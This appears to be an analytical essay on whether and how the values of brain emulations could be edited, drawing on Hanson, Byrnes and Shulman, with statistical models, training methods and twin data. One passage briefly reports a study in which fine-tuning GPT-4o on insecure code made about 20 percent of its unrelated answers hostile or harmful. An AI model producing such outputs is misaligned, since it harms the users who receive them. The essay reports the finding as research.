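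Operators might first ask the template for permission. Hanson suggests, in a different context, that an emulation could agree to the terms of its copies' lives before the copies exist. Sandberg says that if an emulation is destroyed and restored from a backup, losing only its memories since the backup, this may be a "partial death" that is less bad than an ordinary one. He leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for painful or lethal experiments on that basis, and notes that current views on self-experimentation would forbid it. Advance consent is especially doubtful for edits that change values, because the edited copy may no longer accept what the template agreed to.

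Bradley and Saad think Emma's makers could not call the deletions self-defence, since many of the deleted versions were too confused to threaten anyone, and the later ones were dangerous only because the company had made them. The company could call deletion a mercy after everything else it had done to them, but that would mean admitting to the other harms. Bradley and Saad think ethical development could be possible, but they argue for delaying such systems until developers have dealt with these problems.

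If many people refuse to run the search for these reasons, the people who do run it will be an unusual group. Scanning will probably destroy the brain at first, so the earliest emulations may come from people who are happy to take large risks. Of those, the ones who experiment on themselves will be the ones who can bear to create and delete thousands of damaged copies of themselves. Neither trait suggests that they will be careful about preserving their values. (Today's enthusiasts for uploading are unusually likely to worry about the safety of AI, which may partly offset this.)

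Shulman expects that competition could force rivals to adopt an edit that raises productivity, even if it also raises the risk of insanity or changed values. One country could ban such edits, but he thinks the economic cost might be so large that countries without a ban would soon overtake it.

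## How much does the limit depend on how well the brain is understood?

A crude editor has to test thousands of edits because nobody can predict what each one will do. Better predictions would reduce the number of tests needed, and editors could probably make such predictions long before anyone understood how a brain produces thought. They could target known cell types, copy differences between people, learn from earlier edits, or borrow methods for training artificial neural networks. The period when people can run emulations but only edit them blindly may therefore be short, or may never happen.

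### Hanson's thousand tweaks

In *The Age of Em* (2016), which expands his 1994 scenario, Hanson assumes that brains will remain poorly understood even after people can emulate them, so emulations allow only "a limited set of tweaks". He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation once employers can choose among emulations of 1,000 people and 1,000 useful tweaks.

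The thousand tweaks are a condition in an argument about wages, not an estimate of how many tweaks exist or how many would change values. The reasoning is presumably that a worker with many close substitutes can't hold out for more pay. If each of a thousand people could be given any one of the tweaks, there would be a million different candidates. With any two tweaks each, there would be about 500 million.

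In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes Hanson's suggestion that many productive emulations might accept a tweak that greatly reduces their desire for sex and romance. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do that. He compares Hanson's tweaks to the work of someone who can't write a web page but can, with enough prodding, change its background colour.

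In *Variations*, a chapter of his book, Hanson expects the range of feasible tweaks to grow slowly after a first burst of exploration and says it may not add much value. Bayesian Investor's review, *The Age of Em* (2016), reports that Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double IQ before returns diminish.

In an email exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) explained his low expectations by comparing the brain to tangled financial programs from decades ago that survive only as machine code. He argued that even someone with dozens of these programs would find it very hard to extract a generic one. Rafal Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and that neuroscience will have advanced enormously by the time anyone can emulate one. He gave the example of brain–machine interfaces, which move a limb using signals from a few hundred electrodes and bypass the cerebellum and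 spinal cord. Hanson answered that this one case doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software.

Hanson is right that the interface picks up a finished command, and that changing someone's reasons for giving the command is a different problem. But his analogy also has a weakness. If a programmer changes one instruction in a financial program, the program usually crashes or carries on as before, which gives little hint about what to change next. Most numbers in a brain model can be changed slightly, often with only slight effects. Engineers rely on the same property to train artificial networks they don't understand.

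### Can anyone emulate a brain without understanding it?

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, doubts Hanson's premise. He contrasts two kinds of program. The first is an enormous list of individual neurons, their properties, and the types of synapse that connect them. The second looks like complicated machine-learning code, with parts that have names such as "value function", and only its learned contents come from a scan of somebody's brain.

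Byrnes, who works on AI safety, wishes it were possible to emulate a brain without understanding how it works. People could run such an emulation but do little else with it, because random changes would mostly just break it. If they understood the emulation, they could give its cortex ten times as many neurons, or replace every innate drive with a drive to maximise a share price. He thinks they will have to build the kind they understand, because someone who doesn't know what a group of cells is for can't tell what a model of it has left out.

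One of his examples is the reflex that releases milk during suckling. Every few minutes, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together and send a pulse of oxytocin into the blood. Researchers needed twenty years after the first convincing experiments to explain how the cells do this. The mechanism involves chemicals released from dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. But the cells' function can be described in one sentence, so a modeller who knows it could replace them with a simple rule.

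Another example is how animals learn to avoid a food that made them sick. They learn this if the sickness comes a few hours after the food, but not if it comes a few minutes or days after. A new taste starts two molecular processes in the insula, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. A modeller who assumed that neurons respond only to the last few seconds would collect data that made no sense.

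Byrnes also points to metabotropic receptors, which start chains of reactions inside a cell instead of directly opening a channel in its surface. These reactions can change almost anything about the cell, over almost any length of time. All dopamine receptors and all but one family of serotonin receptors work this way. To give an editor a realistic serotonin setting, people would first have to learn a great deal about what serotonin does.

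The examples are good evidence that modellers will have to learn a lot about cells, but weaker evidence that they will have to learn how circuits produce decisions. Designing an edit to a value requires knowing how circuits produce decisions. For example, modellers could understand the milk reflex completely and still not know why the emulated lawyer dislikes low-paying clients.

Commenters suggested other ways to get an opaque program. One described a proposal called "lo-fi uploading", which ignores most of the neuroscience. Researchers would record a real mouse with cameras and sensors, then train an artificial network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. The result would be a simulation rather than an emulation. It would be easy to edit, because anyone who can train it to act like the mouse can train it to act differently. Another commenter proposed that an AI could reverse-engineer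 the brain, scramble the program so that nobody could read it, and then be deleted. The opacity would then be a safety measure that lasted only as long as the scrambling worked.

Understanding the brain might not greatly increase the number of things an editor could adjust. Byrnes thinks the brain has at most a few thousand distinct functional components, because only about 20,000 genes code for proteins and they have to build the rest of the body too. If each component had one setting, the editor would have about as many settings as in Hanson's toolkit, but would know what each one was for.

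### What is better aim worth?

Fisher's geometric model gives a rough answer. With 100 work traits, as before, a blind edit that shifts one value by 0.5 has side effects that add up to a distance of about 5. If an edit's aim is defined as the intended shift divided by the edit's total size, a typical blind edit has an aim of 0.1. The table shows what happens to a template that starts at a distance of 1 from the best point for its work, if the side effects are unrelated to its existing shortcomings.

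| Aim | Total side effects of shifting the value by 0.5 | Distance from the best point afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.97 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.01 |

If the employer will accept a lawyer at a distance of up to 1.5, the edit needs an aim of at least 0.41. Only about one random direction in 100,000 is that good, but even modest knowledge of the brain could make an edit far more likely to reach that aim.

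### Aiming at known cells

The simplest improvement requires only a label for each cell's type. A scan would probably provide these labels, because modellers have to know which rules each cell follows. In 2023, researchers sorted human brain cells by gene activity and distinguished more than 3,000 types. Turning each type up or down would give about 6,000 edits, fewer than the 10,000 in the screen described earlier.

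Animal experiments can narrow the list further. In 2011, Yexica Aponte and colleagues used light to activate about 800 AgRP neurons in mice, and the mice began eating voraciously within minutes. An editor who knew this result could reasonably expect to change an emulation's hunger on the first attempt. In Fisher's model, if editing one cell type affects the value and only ten of the work traits, the share of random directions that are aimed well enough rises from 0.001 percent to about 9 percent.

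Most cell types probably serve several functions, so some side effects would remain. Confining the edit to one region would remove others. Alexander thinks many of the mental side effects of stimulants come from parts of the brain that aren't involved in the useful effect.

Knowing about one cell type might even be enough to change many different values. Alexander worries about employers controlling their workers' reward centres, which he considers worse for the workers than slavery. An employer could train the lawyer to accept low offers by stimulating her dopamine neurons whenever she accepted one, without knowing how her brain represents money or clients. But she might come to crave the stimulation without coming to like the work.

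### Copying differences between people

An editor could also copy changes found in healthy people. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen distinguishes methods that copy what already exists in nature from methods that require researchers to work out what helps. He puts emulation in the second group.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, describes how modellers might simulate a person's proteins from their genes to work out how that person's neurons change over time. An editor with such a program could swap one gene variant for another and run the simulation again. The memo mentions that one variant of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects how people think.

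The editor would need to know which variants are associated with which traits, but not why. Few common variants would do serious harm, since healthy people carry them. But genetic scores for values are weak. Benson-Tilsen cites a score for IQ that explains more than 12 percent of the variation between people. A 2019 study of more than a million people produced a score that explained about 1.6 percent of the variation in willingness to take risks. That is a correlation of about 0.13, so raising the trait by 0.5 standard deviations would take a change of about four standard deviations in the score, even if every variant in it were a real cause.

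Many genetic variants also have much of their effect while the brain is developing. Benson-Tilsen expects gene editing in adults to have much weaker effects than editing before birth, and an emulated adult's brain has already developed too.

Even if the editor skipped the genes and compared the scans directly, a thousand scans would be too few to separate the effects of 1,400 serotonin settings. When there are more settings than people, countless explanations fit the data equally well.

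### Learning from earlier edits

An editor can avoid this problem by creating the variation deliberately. Suppose the editor changes all 1,400 settings slightly and at random in each of 10,000 copies and tests each copy once. The changes spread the copies' values by 0.5 standard deviations, and the test has a random error of the same size. If the effects are small enough to add up, ordinary linear regression can estimate what each setting does. The typical error in an estimate is about 40 percent of a typical effect, but together the estimates predict the effect of a new random edit with a correlation of about 0.93.

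The editor can then move every setting in the helpful direction at once, in proportion to its estimated effect. A change one thirty-fifth the size of a random edit is enough to shift the value by 0.5. If a random edit would have shifted each work trait by 0.5, and those traits depend on the settings in unrelated ways, this smaller edit shifts each one by only about 0.014. This corresponds to an aim of 0.96, the last row of the table, and takes about 190 years of the copies' experience instead of the 6,100 years that a blind screen might take.

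Traits that depend on the same settings as the value would still change along with it. If most of the settings that affect the lawyer's concern for strangers also affect her concern for herself, the editor has to rely on the few that affect the two differently, and change those more. Another problem is that the regression predicts test scores, so it will pick out edits that change only her scores as readily as edits that change what she wants.

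Cowley and colleagues (2024) built a predictor of this general kind for flies, in work mentioned in the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. They silenced more than a dozen types of visual neuron in courting males and trained an artificial network to predict each change in behaviour, switching off the matching unit in the network each time. They concluded that courtship depends on combinations of these cell types, including some involved in behaviour unrelated to other flies. An edit to one of those types would therefore probably have side effects.

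### Training an emulation

Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, calculates the best small change instead of estimating it from thousands of trials. The editor first defines an error *L*, such as the squared difference between the wage the lawyer accepts and the wage her employer wants her to accept. The program calculates how *L* would respond to a slight change in each parameter *θ* and then updates all of them by the rule

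*θ* ← *θ* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*θ*)

where *η* sets the size of the step. In the earlier example with a million equally important connections, independent noise moved a value by 0.0005, while a shared shift of the same size moved it by 0.5. A gradient step with changes of that size also moves it by 0.5. It does so even if half the connections push the value up and half push it down, when a shared shift would do nothing.

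The editor needs a test of the desired behaviour and a program that can calculate these derivatives, but doesn't have to know what any connection is for. Lack of understanding therefore limits this method much less than Hanson's analogy suggests.

Modellers already train simulated circuits this way. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion and used gradient descent to set the unknown properties of its 64 cell types until the model could detect motion. The model's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. In 2025, Michael Deistler and colleagues published Jaxley, software for training models that include realistic electrical currents, and used it on a network with 100,000 parameters. Both projects trained models to perform tasks, and someone could use the same tools to train a model for a different task.

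Scaling this up to a human emulation would be hard. A spike either happens or doesn't, so its derivative is usually zero or undefined, and modellers have to substitute a smooth approximation. Over long runs, if small differences double every simulated second, they grow by a factor of about 10¹⁸ in a minute, and the gradient becomes useless. Storage is also a problem, since *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a realistic emulation would hold 3 to 5 petabytes of synapse data and update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds, or about six billion times a week. Editors could probably train the lawyer's response to a single offer long before they could train her conduct over a month.

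Gradient descent also makes whatever change lowers the error. Convincing the lawyer that wages have collapsed would lower it as well as making her care less about money would. Training can also have much broader effects than the trainer intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The share of its answers to a set of unrelated questions that were hostile or harmful rose from zero to about 20 percent. An editor could penalise changes in the lawyer's other choices, but that would protect only the choices the editor thought to include.

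Similar side effects could arise before anyone deliberately edits an emulation. The essay against emulation research warns that builders who use training to fill gaps in their knowledge will more easily find parts that work than parts that work as a human's do. It describes an emulation that behaves like a person for 30 seconds at a time but gradually drifts towards an alien mind as it learns.

### How long could purely crude editing last?

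In Hanson's scenario, the limit could last for the whole age of emulations. He expects that age to last a year or two on the calendar, but millennia for emulations that run 1,000 times as fast as people. That is a very long time for neuroscience to make so little progress. Alexander points out that emulation would remove the main practical and ethical obstacles to brain research, though the copies might disagree about the ethics. At 1,000 times human speed, the work of explaining the milk reflex, which took researchers twenty years, would take about a week.

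Researchers who study emulations would also have an easier problem than neuroscientists do today. They could record every number in the program, and to edit an emulation they would need to understand only that program, not the living brain it came from.

Complete access to a brain isn't always enough to understand it, however. Byrnes quotes a history of neuroscience, which reports that decades of work on about thirty neurons in the lobster's stomach circuit have not fully explained what they do. AI researchers can read every number in a language model and still can't explain most of its behaviour, but they retrain such models all the time. Hanson may be right that brains will stay hard to understand, but that may not keep them hard to edit.

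Better edits could also speed up the research that produces them. If an edit makes emulated neuroscientists 20 percent more productive, a ten-year project takes a little over eight years. Progress accelerates only if each improvement raises the researchers' productivity by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Hanson's expectation of slow growth depends on this not happening.

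The first emulations may be much slower than Hanson's. The 2026 memo puts their top speed at about five times a human's and their cost at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Twenty years of research would then take at least four years. But those prices would also give an editor a strong reason to fit a predictive model before trying a blind search, since a screen with 6,100 years of experience would cost between $400 billion and $2 trillion at the memo's central estimate.

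There may never be a period when brain edits are crude. The memo forecasts that emulation will arrive after AI that can do most research, so AI neuroscientists could help the first editors. Byrnes reaches the same conclusion because he thinks people will have to understand the brain before they can emulate it.

The parts of the brain that matter most for values may be the last to be understood. Benson-Tilsen sees emulation as a possible route to greater intelligence but thinks it carries a much higher risk of distorted values than the other methods he considers. The structures beneath the cortex strongly influence what people want, but they are more varied than the cortex and would take more work to model. Researchers might therefore improve the lawyer's reasoning while still guessing about her drives.

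Employers may also want less change than their tools allow. Alexander expects competition to produce emulations so drugged and altered that they are no longer human in any way that matters. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that repairing and repurposing what evolution built makes more sense than discarding it. Breaks help people work, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love can hold useful relationships together. If he is right, an employer who understood the lawyer's brain well would leave some of her apparent distractions alone, while a crude editor might remove them because they didn't seem to matter in a week of tests.

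## Would edits add much to the variety that people already have?

Edits would add little at first if employers could choose from a large pool of people. The most extreme of a thousand candidates is typically more than three standard deviations from the average in any one value, while an ordinary drug dose or a well-studied brain lesion shifts people by less than one. Hanson guessed in 1994 that human values are "varied and flexible enough" to make crude modification unnecessary. He was largely right about variety if an employer wants only one unusual value, but adults are less flexible than he implied. Edits become more useful when an employer wants several unusual values in one person or has only a few people to copy.

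### How extreme is the best candidate?

Many human traits roughly follow a bell curve. SAS's *Extreme values* (2019), a page from a company that makes statistical software, describes a simulation that drew 1,000 numbers from such a curve and repeated this 5,000 times. On average, the largest of the thousand was about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the best of *n* candidates:

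expected best ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

It works for two to 100 million candidates. For a million it gives 4.9 standard deviations, only 1.6 more than for a thousand.

Extremes are harder to find when an employer wants several traits at once. If the employer gives equal weight to *k* unrelated traits and picks the candidate with the highest total, the winner's average lead per trait is the lead from selecting on one trait alone, divided by √*k*.

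| Candidates | One trait | Average lead over 4 traits | Average lead over 10 traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Real people may not follow the curve this far out. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* gives the example of height, which fits a bell curve only within two or three standard deviations of the average. The tallest and shortest people are more extreme than the curve predicts, and the same could be true of values. But employers have to find these people with imperfect tests. If a fifth of the variance in test scores is error, the top scorer among a thousand is really about 2.9 standard deviations above average rather than 3.2.

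### Genes and separate lives

Genes explain a good part of these differences. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of human values, reports significant heritability estimates ranging from 24.5 to 85.7 percent. Growing up in the same family generally mattered less. *Heritability of Personality* (Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić, 2017) gives an average estimate of about 40 percent for personality.

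An employer doesn't need to know whether a candidate's values come from genes, because a copy inherits all of them either way. But identical twins are the nearest thing to two copies of one person, so they can show how much people who start out the same diverge when they live separate lives.

Identical twins who grow up together seem to be slightly more alike than those who grow up apart. Hanson claimed that twins who live together are much more different, and used this as evidence that copies would diverge. Bratko and colleagues estimate a personality correlation of 0.54 for identical twins raised together and 0.45 for those raised apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap is 0.77 standard deviations between twins raised together and 0.84 between twins raised apart, compared with 1.13 between two strangers. A member of a million-copy family might still try hard to be different,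 as Hanson expected, but the twin data don't support that idea.

Separate lives do make twins differ, though. A correlation of 0.54 leaves 46 percent of the variance to whatever twins don't share, which is a spread of √0.46, or 0.68 standard deviations. For conservatism, *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites correlations of 0.60 for male and 0.64 for female identical twins in Australia, which leave a spread of about 0.6. Some of this spread is error in the questionnaires, but it is at least comparable to the spread of 0.5 that an editor might get by turning serotonin up in some copies and down in others. However, twins start to diverge in childhood, and copies of an adult would start much later.

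### Training

Psychologists have tried many ways of changing adults on purpose. The table gives the average changes, measured in standard deviations. The first row covers values and the others cover personality.

| What people did | Change | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A session promoting concern for others | 0.53 | 30 minutes |
| Therapy and similar programmes | 0.37 | 24 weeks on average |
| A programme to change a chosen trait | 0.22 | Usually weeks to months |
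| Wanted to change, without a programme | 0.14 | 3 months |
| Nothing in particular | 0.04 | 3 months |

The therapy figure comes from *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017), which covers 207 studies. Patients mostly became more emotionally stable, and the changes lasted after treatment ended. The three rows below it come from *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024). Its estimate of 0.22 is based on only seven studies, and the true average could be from almost zero to 0.43.

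The half-hour session is the most surprising result, because it changed people's ratings of their values about as much as a dose of citalopram changed the price they put on an electric shock. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), volunteers read about the benefits of helping others, ticked off kind things they had done, wrote about one of them, and then wrote an essay to persuade a panel that kindness matters. They also behaved more helpfully afterwards, and in another experiment an effect of 0.43 remained after four weeks.

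An employer shouldn't expect the same success with every value. Nobody has shown, for example, that half an hour of essay writing can make a lawyer indifferent to her own comfort. Most of the 25 experiments in the review tried to increase concern for others, which most people already approve of. Russo and colleagues explain that adults are usually satisfied with their values and see no reason to change them.

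People's descriptions of themselves may also change more than their personalities do. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) gave 165 people aged 19 to 78 eight weekly sessions on handling stress and getting on with others. Older and younger adults improved equally, and their higher ratings of their own emotional stability lasted for a year. But a test of how quickly they associated themselves with calmness showed no change. In *Volitional Personality Development*, Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026) call for studies that also use observed behaviour and the opinions of people who know the participants.

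Life events look even less promising as a way to change people. *Life events and personality change* pools data on 121,187 people and finds reliable but small effects, which are larger for events in work than in love. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (Oeltjen and Kandler, 2026) compares four earlier reviews and finds no effect that appeared in all of them, though three of the four found that starting work makes people more conscientious.

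Training has a clear advantage for emulations because an operator can train one copy, save it as a template and never have to repeat that training. If ten rounds of therapy each added 0.37 standard deviations, the total would be 3.7, but there is no evidence that repeated rounds add up like this. In Küchler's study, self-rated emotional stability stopped rising when the sessions ended.

### Culture

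Culture has changed what people accept much more than any training course has. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson points out that farmers adopted marriage, property, war and inequality, which violated the values of the foragers before them. A farmer a thousand years ago might have doubted that people would spend fifteen years in school and then take orders in large organisations. The change from foraging to farming values took tens of thousands of years, and the change to industrial values a few centuries. Hanson thinks emulations would have thousands of subjective years to adapt.

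No survey measured foragers' attitudes, so any figure in standard deviations is a guess. If everyone whose attitude passes some threshold accepts a practice, a rise in acceptance from 5 to 95 percent means the average attitude has moved by 3.3 standard deviations. That would be about as large as the gap between an average person and the highest scorer in a thousand. This figure may overstate the change in values, because people also accept practices they dislike when the alternative is hunger.

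A bigger problem with applying this history to emulations is that much cultural change happens because children grow up with new customs and their grandparents die. Russo and colleagues report that values change most in adolescence and become fairly stable in adulthood. A population of copied adults has no adolescents and may have no deaths from old age, so it lacks the usual way of replacing old values. Selective copying could replace them instead, but that would again depend on differences between people.

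In his book, Hanson assumes that someone will scan at least dozens of children to supply flexible young minds. Peter McCluskey, a reviewer, doubted that regulators would allow this. Hanson replied that if the gains were huge, a few places that permitted such scans would soon dominate the rest, unless the whole world agreed on a ban. An employer could probably shape the values of an emulated child far more than those of an emulated adult, which is a good reason to want the ban.

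### Accepting deletion after a short task

Shulman's plan to keep replacing copies with fresh ones depends on emulations that accept their own deletion. Steven Poole, who reviewed Hanson's book for the Guardian, thought most people would resist even being uploaded. If someone proposed to upload him and destroy his body, he would take it as a threat of murder.

People's views on survival already differ enough for an employer to find some whose copies would accept dying while other copies live on. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers surveyed believed or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman notes that the survey did not ask about a copy that dies while its siblings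 live on. But a copy could accept death without believing that it survives. He suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

If a third of people would step into the machine, the threshold for doing so is 0.43 standard deviations above the average attitude. Even if accepting routine deletion required another two standard deviations, a deliberately strict assumption, about 0.75 percent of people would accept it. The share among early emulations would probably be higher, because people who think copying is murder won't volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain.

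Training could strengthen the attitude. Shulman points out that even a selfish emulation has a reason to want this training before it makes copies, because if it cares equally about two future copies, it will want them to care equally about each other. However, an emulation can't practise being deleted, since no copy remembers its own deletion. An edit that dulled fear might make a copy's last minute easier, but it would add little to what a willing template already offers, and it may harm the copy's work, for example by leading a lawyer to give bad advice.

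### Working very long hours without resentment

Some people already work most of their waking hours and enjoy it. The lawyer's employer would want skill, appetite for work and an even temper. The best overall candidate out of a thousand would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean across the three traits.

Training suits this case better than the others. Haehner and colleagues found an average gain of 0.31 in conscientiousness. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* reports that productivity, organisation, anxiety and sociability were among the narrower traits that changed most. The researchers suspect that people work hardest on the traits they most want to change. So coaching might help a lawyer who wishes she got more done, but not one who thinks her hours are unfair.

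For short tasks, the employer can avoid fatigue by starting a rested copy each time. But a lawyer who has to remember a case for months will get tired, however much she loves the work. No candidate can stay awake and work well for a month, but an editor might find a change that stops sleepiness from building up. This could fail, because the brain may need sleep for learning. Such an edit would mainly increase her stamina, and whether she resented the extra hours would still depend on her values.

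### Losing the wish for children

Hanson thought that the wish for children might be the hardest value to change, and that indulging it would be a poor investment for emulations. Early technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain, and adults could supply new perspectives more cheaply.

An employer doesn't have to edit out the wish for children, because some people already lack it. Suppose that one adult in five has no such wish. If the wish varies along a bell curve, the threshold for lacking it is only about 0.8 standard deviations below the average. If the employer considers only the 200 such people among a thousand candidates, the best of them in some unrelated trait will be about 2.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 for the best of all thousand.

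Training looks like a weak way to change a template's strong wish for children. None of the programmes above was meant to remove such a wish, and few people would sign up for one that was. Culture has changed how many children people have, as Hanson acknowledged when he mentioned Europe's declining populations, but people who have fewer children don't necessarily want them less.

An edit might reduce the wish for a family, but it could easily reduce other things too. Tenderness towards a baby probably depends partly on the same circuits as affection for friends and colleagues. An employer who wants workers without that wish would do better to copy someone who is fond of her colleagues and never wanted a family.

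### Where edits have an advantage

The employer may want one person who has no wish for children, would accept deletion and has a strong appetite for work. If these values are unrelated, and we assume that one in five people has no wish for children and 0.75 percent would accept deletion, then about 1,500 people in a million would meet the first two conditions. The keenest worker among them would be 3.4 standard deviations above average in appetite for work. Among a thousand candidates, one or two would meet those conditions, and they would probably have only an average appetite for work.

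Screening edits could help. Suppose one edit in fifty leaves a template fit for work, and the effects of these usable edits on her appetite for work have a standard deviation of 0.5. Out of 10,000 edits, 200 would be usable, and a perfect test would pick out one that adds about 1.4. That is more than any training in the table adds, but well short of 3.4. The employer would do better to find more candidates, if it can.

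Hanson thought that very few people might be the source of most emulations. Early emulations would have more experience, lower costs and a proven record, so copies of the "first few dozen" might fill almost every kind of job before anyone else could compete. Many of those few dozen, he thought, might be people frozen after death, if legal permission to experiment on their brains were easier to get. The best of 36 people is about 2.1 standard deviations above average in any one trait. If screening edits added another 1.4, the result would be 3.5, slightly better than the best of a thousand unedited people.

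Edits could also take a value beyond the human range, but this would require several successful screens. Starting from the best of a thousand people, one screen would reach about 4.6 standard deviations above the average, which an employer could match by considering about 280,000 candidates. Three screens that each added as much would reach about 7.4. On a bell curve, only one person in ten trillion is that extreme, and far fewer than ten trillion people have ever lived. Later screens would probably add less, though, and a bell curve is not a reliable guide to real traits that far from the average.

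The examples from human patients also give little reason to expect that a crude edit would create a wholly new goal rather than strengthen an existing one. The journalist who became devoted to fine dining after brain damage came to care more about a pleasure that most people know. A crude edit might likewise make an emulation care much more than anyone else about finishing contracts.

### Value changes that nobody asked for

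Hanson's guess is about whether employers would need edits to get the values they want. But competition could also force them to adopt edits that raise productivity, as Shulman warned, and some of those edits might change values by accident.

Hanson's account of pay makes this more likely. He explains in a footnote that emulations compete on wages "per product produced, not per time spent". If the lawyer finishes each contract in half the time, she can match the price of a rival who accepts half her hourly pay. An investor would therefore treat a gain in speed like a willingness to work for less, and would have little reason to ask what else the edit did.

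The size of the side effect depends on the edit. In Fisher's model, where every edit affects all traits equally, 50 small edits would move an unrelated value by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Edits to neuromodulators would probably have larger side effects. Suppose an employer adopts four edits because they keep lawyers calm under pressure, and each also shifts concern for strangers by 0.5 standard deviations. The total shift would typically be 1 standard deviation if the directions are random, and 2 if all four edits reduce concern.

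Choosing among unedited people also has side effects. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* puts the largest correlations between the main personality traits and political attitudes at about 0.2 to 0.3, and conscientious people tend to be more socially conservative. An employer who copies the most conscientious person in a thousand could therefore expect that person to be up to 1 standard deviation more socially conservative than average, even if the employer ignored politics when choosing.

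An employer can interview a person before copying her, and other people with similar values have lived lives that show how such values turn out, but an edit has no such history. If two firms speed up their lawyers with different edits, the two groups may come to want different things, and every new copy will inherit a difference that neither firm intended.
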